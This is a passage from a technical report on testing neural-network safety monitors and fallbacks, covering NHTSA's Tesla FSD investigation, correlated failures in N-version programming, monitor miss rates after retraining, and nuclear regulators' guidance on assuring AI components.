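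According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's replies, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 30 metres per second, an alert one second before impact leaves 30 metres, which is too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to start braking.

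Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. It told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla also claimed in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras, according to the NHTSA document that closed the preliminary evaluation.

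The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting and plans to examine six more incidents.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asked how long the system takes at each stage: from when an obscured area comes into view until it recognises the problem, from detection until it alerts the driver, and from the alert until it disengages. NHTSA also asked whether the car slows down by itself, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. With those distances and a measured reaction time, a tester could calculate a safe speed for each condition, as in the table above.

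Other questions concern the driver. In 2024, an update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen could miss a silent alert, and NHTSA asked for any tests of how the change affected safety. It also asked for studies of reaction times and for Tesla's view of 15 public statements, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe such a statement have less reason to watch the road in snow. Separately, NHTSA asked whether changes that reduced needless braking had also made the system miss more real hazards.

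Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA does not appear to have published them, or a conclusion, by mid-November. NHTSA may close its engineering analysis without finding a defect, or it may require a recall or other measures, according to *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* in Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. Land Line counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case, nearly all of them fully redacted or requests for redaction, so outsiders cannot check how Tesla tested the warning.

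A later crash illustrates why the test with an inattentive person matters. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, though they had not independently confirmed this.

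Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi that began commercial service in Texas in September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Passengers cannot take over with conventional controls, so the taxi's safety depends more on fallbacks such as stopping.

### When stopping is the hazard

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show the danger of stopping on a motorway. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes both, based on reports by the news site Electrek. In Florida, a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a motorway at about 9.25 pm, and a lorry knocked it into a second lorry. In Arizona, another Model 3 stopped on a motorway just after 3 am, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died.

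Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's filings with NHTSA, which list a driver-assistance system as verified to have been engaged and the cars' speed as zero. Tesla had the description of events, the software version and the field on the system's operating area redacted as confidential business information, so the public does not know why the cars stopped. The network may have detected an obstacle that was not there, or the system may have stopped because a driver did not respond to a warning. A technical fault or something the driver did could also have been the cause. The crashes are evidence that stopping in a live lane can kill, but they do not establish that a fallback stopped the cars.

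*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem of redacted records.

When the fallback stops the car, the drivers behind need enough time to react and brake. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second who takes 2.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 150 metres to stop. With the same speed and reaction time, a loaded lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 188. Drivers must also realise that the car is stationary, which is difficult at night because its tail lights look much like those of a moving car.

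A test of the stopping fallback therefore has to include traffic behind the car, with some drivers who are distracted or too close. The tester should vary where the car stops, for example just beyond a bend, in a tunnel or in the middle lane, and whether its hazard lights come on. Each run should continue until the car has left the lane or someone has made the scene safe, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have counted both of these stops as successes.

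The tester should compare the stop with alternatives such as driving on slowly to the next exit or pulling over while the sensors still work, all from the same starting point. The best choice may differ between an empty street and a motorway, so one response to every alarm is unlikely to suit both. The log should also record whether the network, the monitor, the fallback or the driver caused each stop.

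## When the network and its backup fail together

The tests so far give separate figures for the network, the monitor and the fallback. It is tempting to multiply these figures to find out how often an error gets past all three, but the result can be far too low. The chance of an uncaught failure is the residual hazard from the scoring of the monitor, which is the network's error rate times the miss rate given failure:

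P(uncaught failure) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses | network fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the fallback can also fail, the last term becomes the chance that either the monitor or the fallback fails, given that the network has failed. The formula is always right, but testers make mistakes when they fill in the last term with a number from other circumstances, such as an average over all kinds of weather or a result for an older version of the network.

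### Why multiplying averages goes wrong

Suppose a car's network has to detect pedestrians, and each pedestrian near the road counts as one encounter.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 99% | 1% |
| Chance that the network fails | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Miss rate given failure | 5% | 60% |
| Uncaught failures per 100,000 encounters in all weather | 2.5 | 30 |

The last row of the table adds up to about 32 uncaught failures in 100,000 encounters. That is nearly six times the figure of about 5.5 obtained by multiplying the network's average failure rate by the monitor's average miss rate. The network's average failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about one in 1,000, and the monitor's average miss rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 5.5%.

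The average miss rate is misleading because it gives fog a weight of only 1%, although half of the network's failures happen in fog. If the tester weights the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of the failures, the average is about 33%. Multiplying this by the network's failure rate gives the correct rate at which the network and its backup fail together.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, derive the size of the mistake. In this report's terms, their result is

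P(uncaught failure) = average failure rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive if the monitor tends to miss more in conditions where the network fails more, and negative if it tends to miss less in those conditions. Popov and Strigini stress that nobody knows its sign in advance, so the simple product is neither an upper nor a lower limit. The runway detector's monitors give an example of each sign. In the strongest artificial noise, which quadrupled the network's errors, the internal monitor missed a larger share of them than usual, while the input monitor missed none.

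Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion about mathematical guarantees in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. One error limit for the whole network is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system, but otherwise the guarantee should apply to each individual input.

### Separately written programs with the same faults

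The classic evidence that separately built parts can fail together comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, a computer runs all of them, and a vote decides the output. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million runs.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

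Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

For example, a program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from California failed on 936. They failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. An engineer who used the Virginia program to back up the California one might have expected the backup to fail 0.23% of the time, but it would have failed in 35% of the cases where it was needed.

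Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places.

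Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse them of making inaccurate statements about it. Still, the experiment covered only one problem, the programs were at most 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson themselves say the result may not extend to other programs.

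Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the theory behind such results, which Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the chance that a program picked at random from all those that people might have written fails on x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives

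P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence would predict. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult; otherwise, it makes joint failures more common.

In the example above, suppose engineers replace the monitor with a second, separately trained network. Each network fails on 0.0005 of clear encounters and 0.05 of foggy ones, and the two fail independently within each kind of weather. Squaring the average failure rate gives one joint failure in a million encounters. The variance in the failure rate between clear and foggy weather adds another 24, nearly all of them in fog.

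Majority voting can still help. Littlewood and colleagues report that in Knight and Leveson's data, majority votes among three programs were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. However, some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI systems. Using models from several companies, they obtained 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs shared a fault, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different companies' models and different languages did not prevent the shared fault.

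Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one program with 10,469 failures, which the other two programs in any group could outvote. Voting cannot correct a fault that two of the three programs share, and about 32% of the groups still failed on some inputs.

Unlike a second version of the same program, a monitor only has to check the answer. Popov and Strigini note that engineers often question the value of N-version programming but accept checkers as obviously good practice. One reason is that a checker is usually simpler, and another is that it does a different job, so its mistakes should be different too. Popov and Strigini do not dispute that these differences are worth having, but they show that the covariance affects checkers as well, so engineers still have to measure how often the checker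 and the program fail together.

### A safer driver with a less effective monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured this for a neural network that drives a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. They saved the network at five stages of training and paired each version with the same safety monitor, a program without machine learning. The monitor measured the distance and speed of objects ahead with a laser sensor that the network did not use, and made an emergency stop if the network failed to brake in time.

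Each version drove through 2,400 scenarios, made from 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded runs with the monitor, which could apply the brakes only in the last two seconds before a crash. This kept early false alarms from changing the run. The miss rate is the share of crashes that the monitor did not prevent, so it includes cases in which the car braked but could not stop in time.

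The table compares the network after the second and fifth stages of training. The first number in each pair is for the second stage.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Miss rate | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, 0.29 | 24%, 43% | 0.120, 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48, 0.32 | 27%, 46% | 0.130, 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69, 0.51 | 25%, 40% | 0.173, 0.204 |
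| Twice as many of both | 0.74, 0.55 | 26%, 40% | 0.192, 0.220 |

The extra training made the network safer on its own, but it made the monitor less effective. With twice as many vehicles, the later network had 26% fewer crashes than the earlier one without the monitor, but 18% more with it. If engineers had measured the monitor's miss rate on the earlier network and reused it for the later one, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, which is 39% below the correct figure of 0.174.

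Suppose, for example, that the first version of a network causes 100 dangerous situations that would each end in a crash without the monitor. The monitor prevents 90% of the crashes in the 80 situations that are easy for it and 20% in the 20 that are hard, so it misses 8 + 16 = 24. Training then reduces the easy situations to 30 but introduces a new kind of failure that raises the hard ones to 30. The network now causes only 60 dangerous situations, but the monitor misses 3 + 24 = 27 crashes, so the car is less safe. If training had only removed failures, the number of crashes could not have risen, even if the monitor missed a larger share of them.

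The separate sensor did not prevent the problem, because the network and the monitor can do poorly in the same situations for different reasons. But training does not always have this effect. In normal traffic, crashes without the monitor fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per kilometre between the first and second stages, while the miss rate stayed at 24%.

Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can occur and do not claim to know how common it is. Even their best network crashed about once every three kilometres in normal traffic, so its failures may differ greatly from those of a mature car. They trained the network only once and give no margins of error, so the small difference in normal traffic, 0.120 against 0.125, could be due to chance. The monitor could not cause crashes in their replays, but a real monitor might by braking suddenly.

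They conclude that engineers need to retest the whole system after every change to the network. Guerin and colleagues likewise warn that a monitor's scores are valid only for the network and operating conditions used in the test.

### Disturbing what the parts share

To look for common causes of failure, the tester lists everything that the network, the monitor and the fallback share. The list might include a camera, a clock, a power supply, a set of training pictures and the people who labelled them. It should also include conditions such as heat and vibration. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

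The tester then disturbs each shared item and looks for failures in more than one part.

| Shared item | Disturbance | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt on the lens | Whether the monitor still catches errors, and whether the fallback still works |
| Clock | A stop, or a jump of half a second | Whether the monitor notices late pictures |
| Power supply | A brief drop in voltage | Whether the fallback starts while the computers restart |
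| Training pictures | Retraining without one kind of weather | Whether the network and monitor both fail in that weather |

A shared clock is easy to overlook. Suppose a monitor rejects pictures more than 0.2 seconds old, and calculates each picture's age by subtracting its time stamp from the current time. If the camera and the monitor use the same clock and it stops, every picture stamped after that will appear to have an age of zero, however old it is. A separate timer in the monitor would reveal the fault.

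When the network and its monitor share a camera, a tester can measure the effect of sharing by running the same scenarios twice. In the first set of runs, the tester blurs only the network's copy of the picture. In the second, the tester blurs the camera itself, so the monitor receives the blurred picture too. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 network failures in the first set and 40 of 100 in the second, sharing the camera accounts for the difference.

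The tester can't change the training pictures during a run, so they have to train new copies of the network and the monitor. They can train one copy of each without any pictures of, for example, wet roads. If both copies then fail on wet roads, a gap in the real training set could disable the original network and monitor too. To check for shared labelling mistakes, the tester can train copies on pictures in which some distant pedestrians have the wrong label. A monitor trained to recognise the network's errors might then treat a missed pedestrian as a correct answer.

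A monitor can also depend on the network because it uses some of the network's results. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a safety layer that takes in information from the learned part of an autonomous vehicle, so engineers can no longer assume that the layer is free of faults. The paper proves that the original guarantee still holds if this information comes from functions independent of the one being guarded, and it treats lane detection as such a function. But if lane detection and obstacle detection use the same camera, fog could impair both. The tester should check whether the two functions are independent by disturbing the camera and counting how often they fail together.

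The tester also needs a source of correct answers that neither the network nor the backup has influenced. Knight and Leveson criticise earlier experiments that took two programs to be correct whenever they agreed, because such a test cannot detect an error that both programs make. Similarly, a tester who marks the network against the backup's answers will count every shared error as a success.

### Different sensors and conflicting readings

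Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail for the same reason. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with several instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical methods. In a car, glare that blinds a camera would leave a radar working. A second camera of the same type would help against a broken lens but not against glare.

Two sensors will sometimes disagree, so the system needs a rule for what to do then. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and reports a false obstacle once every 100 hours. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.01% of obstacles if the misses are independent, and 1% if they always coincide. It also brakes needlessly about twice every 100 hours. If it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, needless braking becomes rare, but the car may miss up to 2% of obstacles.

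Correct sensors can disagree too, because every measurement contains some random error. Suppose a camera and a radar both measure the distance to the car ahead, each with a standard error of 1 metre. Their difference then has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 metres. An alarm for differences above 3 metres would go off in about 3.4% of comparisons, or about once every three seconds if the system makes ten comparisons a second. Requiring five such differences in a row would reduce this to about once in 600 hours, as long as successive errors are independent. But it would also delay a genuine alarm by about half a second, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres.

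Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s with simple rules for when two programs disagree. The wing flaps of the Airbus A310 had two separately written control programs, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for longer than a set time. The crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs gave different results. Both rules work because each system has a response that is safe whichever program is right.

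A car on a motorway has no equally safe response. A third sensor would allow a vote, but fog may impair both a camera and a laser sensor, which could then outvote a radar that was right. If radar made the combined signal noisier, as Tesla argued, that is a reason to improve the rule for handling conflicts, but relying on only one kind of sensor would still be dangerous. A different kind of sensor seems worth adding if the car can respond mildly to disagreement, for instance by slowing down early to allow more time to find out which sensor is right. The tester should create conflicts by shifting each sensor's readings in turn, and count the resulting needless braking as lost availability.

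### How many failures the test needs

Only the cases in which the network fails provide evidence about the miss rate given failure. If the monitor catches all n failures in a test, and the failures are independent, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate p comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 300 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. A test that allows some misses has to be larger to support the same conclusion.

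| Misses allowed | Network failures needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Extending the test after each miss until the monitor passes would raise the chance of passing an inadequate monitor above 5%. Failures from the same drive, like pictures of the same runway, are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent failures.

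If the network fails once in 1,000 encounters, natural driving takes about 300,000 encounters to produce 300 failures. A failure rate of one in 1,000 and a miss rate below 1% give fewer than one uncaught failure in 100,000 encounters. Observing 300,000 encounters without an uncaught failure would show the same thing directly, again with 95% confidence, so measuring the network's failure rate and the backup's miss rate separately doesn't reduce the amount of natural driving needed.

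Injecting failures requires far fewer encounters. In artificial fog that makes the network fail in 5% of encounters, 6,000 encounters would supply 300 failures. However, the resulting limit on the monitor's miss rate applies only to the mix of failures in the test. Suppose the tester produces 270 failures with blur and 30 with fog, and the monitor catches them all. The limit is 1% for this mix but 9.5% for fog alone. If failures in service are split equally between fog and blur, the overall miss rate could be almost 5%.

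Popov and Strigini explain when injected faults can represent natural ones. To test a computer's protection against cosmic radiation, engineers can expose it to the same types of radiation at a higher intensity. Faults then occur more often, but their mix should be about the same, so the measured miss rate should also apply in normal use. Faults that testers insert into software have no such connection with the faults that programmers leave by accident. If the mix changes, the true miss rate could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%. Artificial fog and blur seem more like inserted software faults, unless the tester has shown that they cause the same kinds of failure as real fog and blur.

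The best approach is therefore to collect enough failures in each condition and weight the results by each condition's share of failures in natural driving. If the tester cannot collect enough failures in fog, the cautious choice is to assume the monitor misses all of them. In the pedestrian example, this raises the estimate from 32 to 52 uncaught failures in 100,000 encounters. If the car could reliably recognise fog and refuse to drive in it, only the 2.5 from clear weather would remain.

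Testing cannot confirm extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and colleagues cite a usual target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for aircraft flight controls. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Two less reliable parts could together meet the target if they failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates either. If two parts each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and do so independently, they should fail together in one hour out of ten billion. A test of a million hours would probably contain no joint failure even if the true rate were 1,000 times higher.

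## From test results to a safety claim

A regulator cannot decide whether a system is safe enough for a particular job from an error rate or a count of avoided crashes alone. The developer has to make a claim about each hazard and show how the test results support it. In Britain, nuclear operators must show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would take effort out of all proportion to its benefit.

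Adelard describes three claims that can help to show this: that failure of the network is harmless, that other parts of the system prevent any harm the network could cause, or that the network leaves some risk but removes greater ones. Most systems need a mixture, because a claim that suits one hazard may not suit another.

### Failure of the network is harmless

Suppose a network chooses how far to open a valve, and a mechanical stop limits the valve to a safe flow. The safety claim is that the plant stays safe whatever the network does, so it doesn't depend on the network's error rate or on detecting wrong outputs. To test this claim, the tester disconnects the network and feeds the rest of the system the worst outputs it could receive, including extreme values, rapid changes and no output. Rapid changes matter because, as Adelard notes, a network can react strongly to slight noise and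 make a steady signal oscillate. Constant movement between two valve settings may damage the pipework even if each setting is safe.

The number of possible outputs limits this kind of test. One valve with 100 settings needs 100 tests, but six such valves would need a trillion to cover every combination. Adelard expects the claim to work only for simple outputs or for systems with physical limits, such as a robot confined to an area where it cannot do damage. It also points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe, so the developer must still show that the network is better than the alternatives.

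Harm can also arise indirectly. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators, gives the example of a system that analyses a turbine's maintenance records and recommends skipping some of the work. The system controls nothing, but less maintenance could cause more unexpected turbine shutdowns. The reactor would then shut down too, putting extra demands on its safety systems. To find such effects, the tester has to trace how people and machines act on the network's advice.

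### Other parts prevent the harm

Most of the tests described so far support this claim. The developer needs the network's error rate in each condition, the share of those errors that the monitor misses, the lead time, and the fallback's success rate in the situations where it will start. The developer also needs evidence of how often the network, monitor and fallback fail together.

The safety claim is easiest to support when another part of the system can check every output before anyone uses it. Adelard gives the example of testing a planned sequence of actions on a simulated copy of the plant. Even a network that often fails could then be acceptable, provided the check is reliable.

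*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes two planned uses of AI that show how much depends on what the check covers. ONR is the British regulator for which Adelard wrote its report. In one use, AI sorts radiographs of welds into those it clears and those it flags as having unacceptable defects. A radiographer reviews the flagged films but only a sample of the cleared ones.

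The target is a 90% chance of detecting an unacceptable defect, with 95% confidence, which is the industry's current standard. Finding the defects in 29 out of 29 defective welds would be enough to show this, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. But a system that only just met the target would clear one defective weld in ten. Having the radiographer recheck a random 5% of the cleared films would help to measure the miss rate, but would catch only about one in twenty of the missed defects. ONR also reports that the developers train and test the system only on pictures of defects, so the test cannot measure how often the system would reject a sound weld.

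In the other use, a network picks out particular items from mixed nuclear waste, and a radiation detector that uses no machine learning checks its picks. The network currently detects about 80% of the items it is meant to find. If the detector checks only the network's picks, it can catch wrong ones but not the 20% or so that the network misses. According to ONR, the existing manual process sends no items to the wrong place, and the developers want to match that. To do so, they would need another check on the waste left behind.

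### The network removes greater risks

Workers handle some radioactive materials through gloves fixed into the wall of a sealed box. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that if AI took over this work, the risk of it damaging the box might be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower radiation dose for workers. To support such a claim, the developer has to compare the new way of working with the old one, including everything people must do when the AI fails.

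Suppose workers who sort waste by hand receive a total of 10 millisieverts of radiation a year, and a robot reduces this to 2. Whenever the robot stops, someone has to go in and restart it, which adds 0.4 millisieverts. With 10 stops a year the total is 6 millisieverts, so the robot helps. With 30 stops it is 14, which is worse than sorting by hand. False alarms from the monitor cause additional stops, so a very cautious alarm threshold could cancel the robot's benefit.

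Adelard similarly warns about replacing one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones. Each crash should do less damage, but if all the vehicles use the same network, one fault could affect them all.

ONR notes that there is often little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives. It suggests collecting some during trials and early operation, under strict controls that the operator can relax as the evidence grows.

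### What the nuclear reports advise

None of these documents is a binding rule. Adelard wrote its report under contract, ONR's report is not a formal regulatory position, and the joint paper carries a disclaimer that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

Adelard advises developers not to rely heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) errors at present. Such monitors learn from the training data what counts as normal, so they have many of the same weaknesses as the network. They also depend on the training data matching what the system will encounter in service. If the training set accidentally includes pictures from a faulty camera, for example, the monitor may treat that fault as normal. Adelard recommends making the networks themselves more robust, and using the hazard analysis to work out what would happen if an OOD error went undetected.

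Adelard is also cautious about testing. Testers of ordinary software focus on boundary values, such as the exact speed at which a warning should come on, because the program behaves predictably between them. A network can have defects far from any boundary that a tester could identify. Developers also often split one collection of data into a training set and a test set, so the test cannot reveal faults common to the whole collection.

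CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC consider it impossible to gain significant assurance of most AI systems' safety from testing alone, and they say that no method exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. Taken literally, the second claim seems too strong, because enough independent trials put an upper limit on the failure rate, though only for the conditions tested.

The joint paper advises developers to ensure that failure of the AI component is tolerable or that more robust systems mitigate it, but it does not advise them to assume that the component will fail. A British pilot project in 2023, described in Operations Engineer, gave that stricter advice for cases where failure could have significant consequences. It recommended setting the component's probability of failure to 1 until better ways of assessing its uncertainty are available.

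This assumption greatly changes the estimated accident rate. Suppose a network fails in one encounter out of 1,000, and its backup fails in one out of 100 of those cases. The measured rates give one accident in 100,000 encounters. If the developer has to assume that the network always fails, and the backup's failure rate stays the same, the estimate rises to one in 100. Only a better backup can then lower it, however well the network does in tests. The developer must also decide what kind of failure to assume, because a network that produces no output is much easier to protect against than one that gives a plausible wrong answer.

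### The case for relying on monitors

One objection is that such caution would rule out many useful systems. Adelard itself thinks that a conventional program can seldom take over a network's task. If developers could not rely on monitors either, they would have to leave the task to people, who also make mistakes. Monitors do reduce risk. The three in Dario and colleagues' runway study together roughly halved the residual hazard, and the one in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations prevented more than half of the crashes.

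These results justify relying on monitors, but only in proportion to their measured benefit. A monitor that halves the risk is not enough for a developer who needs a thousandfold reduction, and rejecting runway images at random would have achieved most of that halving.

A conventional backup may be able to reach a safe state without doing the network's job, which also weakens the objection about such backups. The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations could not have driven the car to its destination, but it could apply the brakes. The objection is strongest for aircraft and other machines that cannot simply stop.

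A sensible compromise is to credit the monitor with the reduction measured for this network in each condition, using the upper confidence limit on the miss rate. In untested conditions, the developer should assume that the monitor misses every error. ONR is somewhat more optimistic than the 2023 project and now sees signs that arranging the whole system suitably can make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

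### The draft standard and the rules for vehicles and aircraft

ISO (2025) has drafted an international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. In June 2026, ISO's French page listed it as a final draft awaiting formal approval, while the English page still showed an earlier stage. The requirements below come from the December 2025 draft and may change.

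The draft requires developers to set and justify the pass thresholds before the assessment. They must test each disturbance separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations. Chen, Cui and their colleagues did not test such combinations in their robot studies.

One of the draft's criteria counts a network as robust if its performance falls by less than a chosen threshold when conditions change. This could mislead, because with a threshold of five percentage points, a network that drops from 99% to 93% accuracy fails, while one that drops from 60% to 58% passes despite making far more errors. The tester should therefore also set a minimum accuracy under the changed conditions.

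If the system relies on handing over to an operator, the draft allows the assessment to focus on how well the system detects out-of-distribution inputs. Such an assessment does not cover what the operator does after the handover.

Some vehicle rules cover the fallback directly. UN Regulation 157 applies to cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's constant attention. Under its original text, adopted in 2020, the car asks the driver to take over when it can no longer continue. If the driver does not respond, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the request before doing so, but may begin to stop at once after a severe failure. At 60 km/h, the highest speed the original text allowed, the car travels about 167 metres in those ten seconds. The tester should check that it can still drive itself for that long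 despite the problem that triggered the request.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes an arrangement like the Simplex architecture. A developer who uses this arrangement needs particularly strong evidence for the monitor and the simpler controller, because the safety claim depends on them.

### When to test again

Adelard considers any change to the training data, the model or the training process likely to require complete revalidation. Even reordering the training pictures can significantly change the network. ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation and recommends assessing each change's likely impact first. The two positions are partly compatible, since ONR's advice also covers maintenance and other changes that do not alter the network.

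The safest approach is to treat a retrained network as a new one and assess other changes individually. If a software update doesn't change the network's outputs on a large set of stored inputs or increase the time needed to compute them, the earlier test results probably still apply.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | All tests of the network and monitor, the choice of alarm threshold, and whole-system runs with and without the monitor |
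| New type of sensor | Tests of noise and sensor faults, the monitor's false alarms, and fallback tests if the fallback uses the sensor |
| New operating area | The hazard analysis, tests on recordings from the area, and a check that the fallback has somewhere safe to stop |
| Detected drift | The network's error rate and the monitor's miss rate on newly labelled inputs |
| New computer or number format | A comparison of outputs, response times and the effects of flipped bits |
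| New monitor or fallback | Whole-system runs and deliberate starts of the fallback |

Moving a system to another building can put it in a new operating area. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of moving a fire-detecting camera system from an auxiliary building to a room with safety equipment. The new room may have different lighting and machinery, and a missed fire there could be much more serious. ONR would require a new assessment for such a move, although experience from the first use could speed it up.

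When a monitor detects drift, the operator should restrict the system until the new results are available, because the old error rate may no longer apply. Retraining may solve the problem, but the three regulators warn that it can introduce new biases.

Some faults will not trigger a drift alarm. The ISO draft therefore requires developers to collect data regularly while the network is in service and check whether the network still meets the original thresholds on that data. They must test more often where the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning in service, they must test each updated version on both the old and the new data.

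### How a small update can undo earlier results

When engineers repair ordinary software, they can often show that the change affects only one part of the program. But training a neural network adjusts internal numbers that it uses for many inputs, so adding a few pictures of wet runways to the training data can change its answers on dry ones.

After a network is updated, its monitor may miss more errors than before, as in some of Terrosi and colleagues' tests, even if the network's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network is wrong on 50 of 1,000 test pictures, and its monitor misses five of these errors. An update corrects 20 errors that the monitor used to catch and introduces 20 new ones, of which the monitor misses 14. The accuracy is still 95%, but the monitor now misses 19 errors instead of five.

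To find such changes, the tester runs both versions on the same inputs and lists every input the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The tester can then check whether the monitor catches these new errors and whether any are especially dangerous. An update that passes this comparison still needs the other tests.

### Judging someone else's test report

A reader can use the questions below to look for weaknesses in a test report. The right-hand column gives a failure each question could expose.

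| Question | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|
| Did the tester use the same versions of the network, monitor and fallback as the system in service? | The monitor misses new errors introduced by retraining. |
| Did the tester fix the pass criteria before seeing the results? | The system passes only because the tester chose the easier criterion afterwards. |
| Did the developers know which disturbances the test would use? | The monitor recognises blur from its training but misses an unfamiliar kind of distortion. |
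| Did the tester score the monitor against the network's errors? | The monitor accepts ordinary-looking pictures that the network gets wrong. |
| How many correct outputs did the monitor reject? | The monitor looks safe because it rejects almost everything. |
| Did the tester include mild disturbances and measure them in physical units? | The network fails in haze that is too thin to trigger the monitor. |
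| Did the tester combine disturbances? | The robot copes with a worn gripper or a dirty camera, but not with both. |
| How many independent network failures did the test include in each condition? | The monitor caught all 12 failures in fog, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. |
| Did the tester run the same situations with and without the monitor's protection? | The fallback causes accidents that the overall totals hide. |
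| Did the tester measure delays on the system's own computer? | The monitor detects the error, but too late for the car to brake. |
| Did the tester start the fallback in difficult situations and continue until everyone was safe? | The car stops as intended, and then a lorry hits it. |
| Did the tester disturb the sensors, clocks and power supplies that the parts share? | One fault disables the network and its backup together. |
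| Did the correct answers come from an independent source? | The network and its backup make the same mistake, and the tester marks both as right. |
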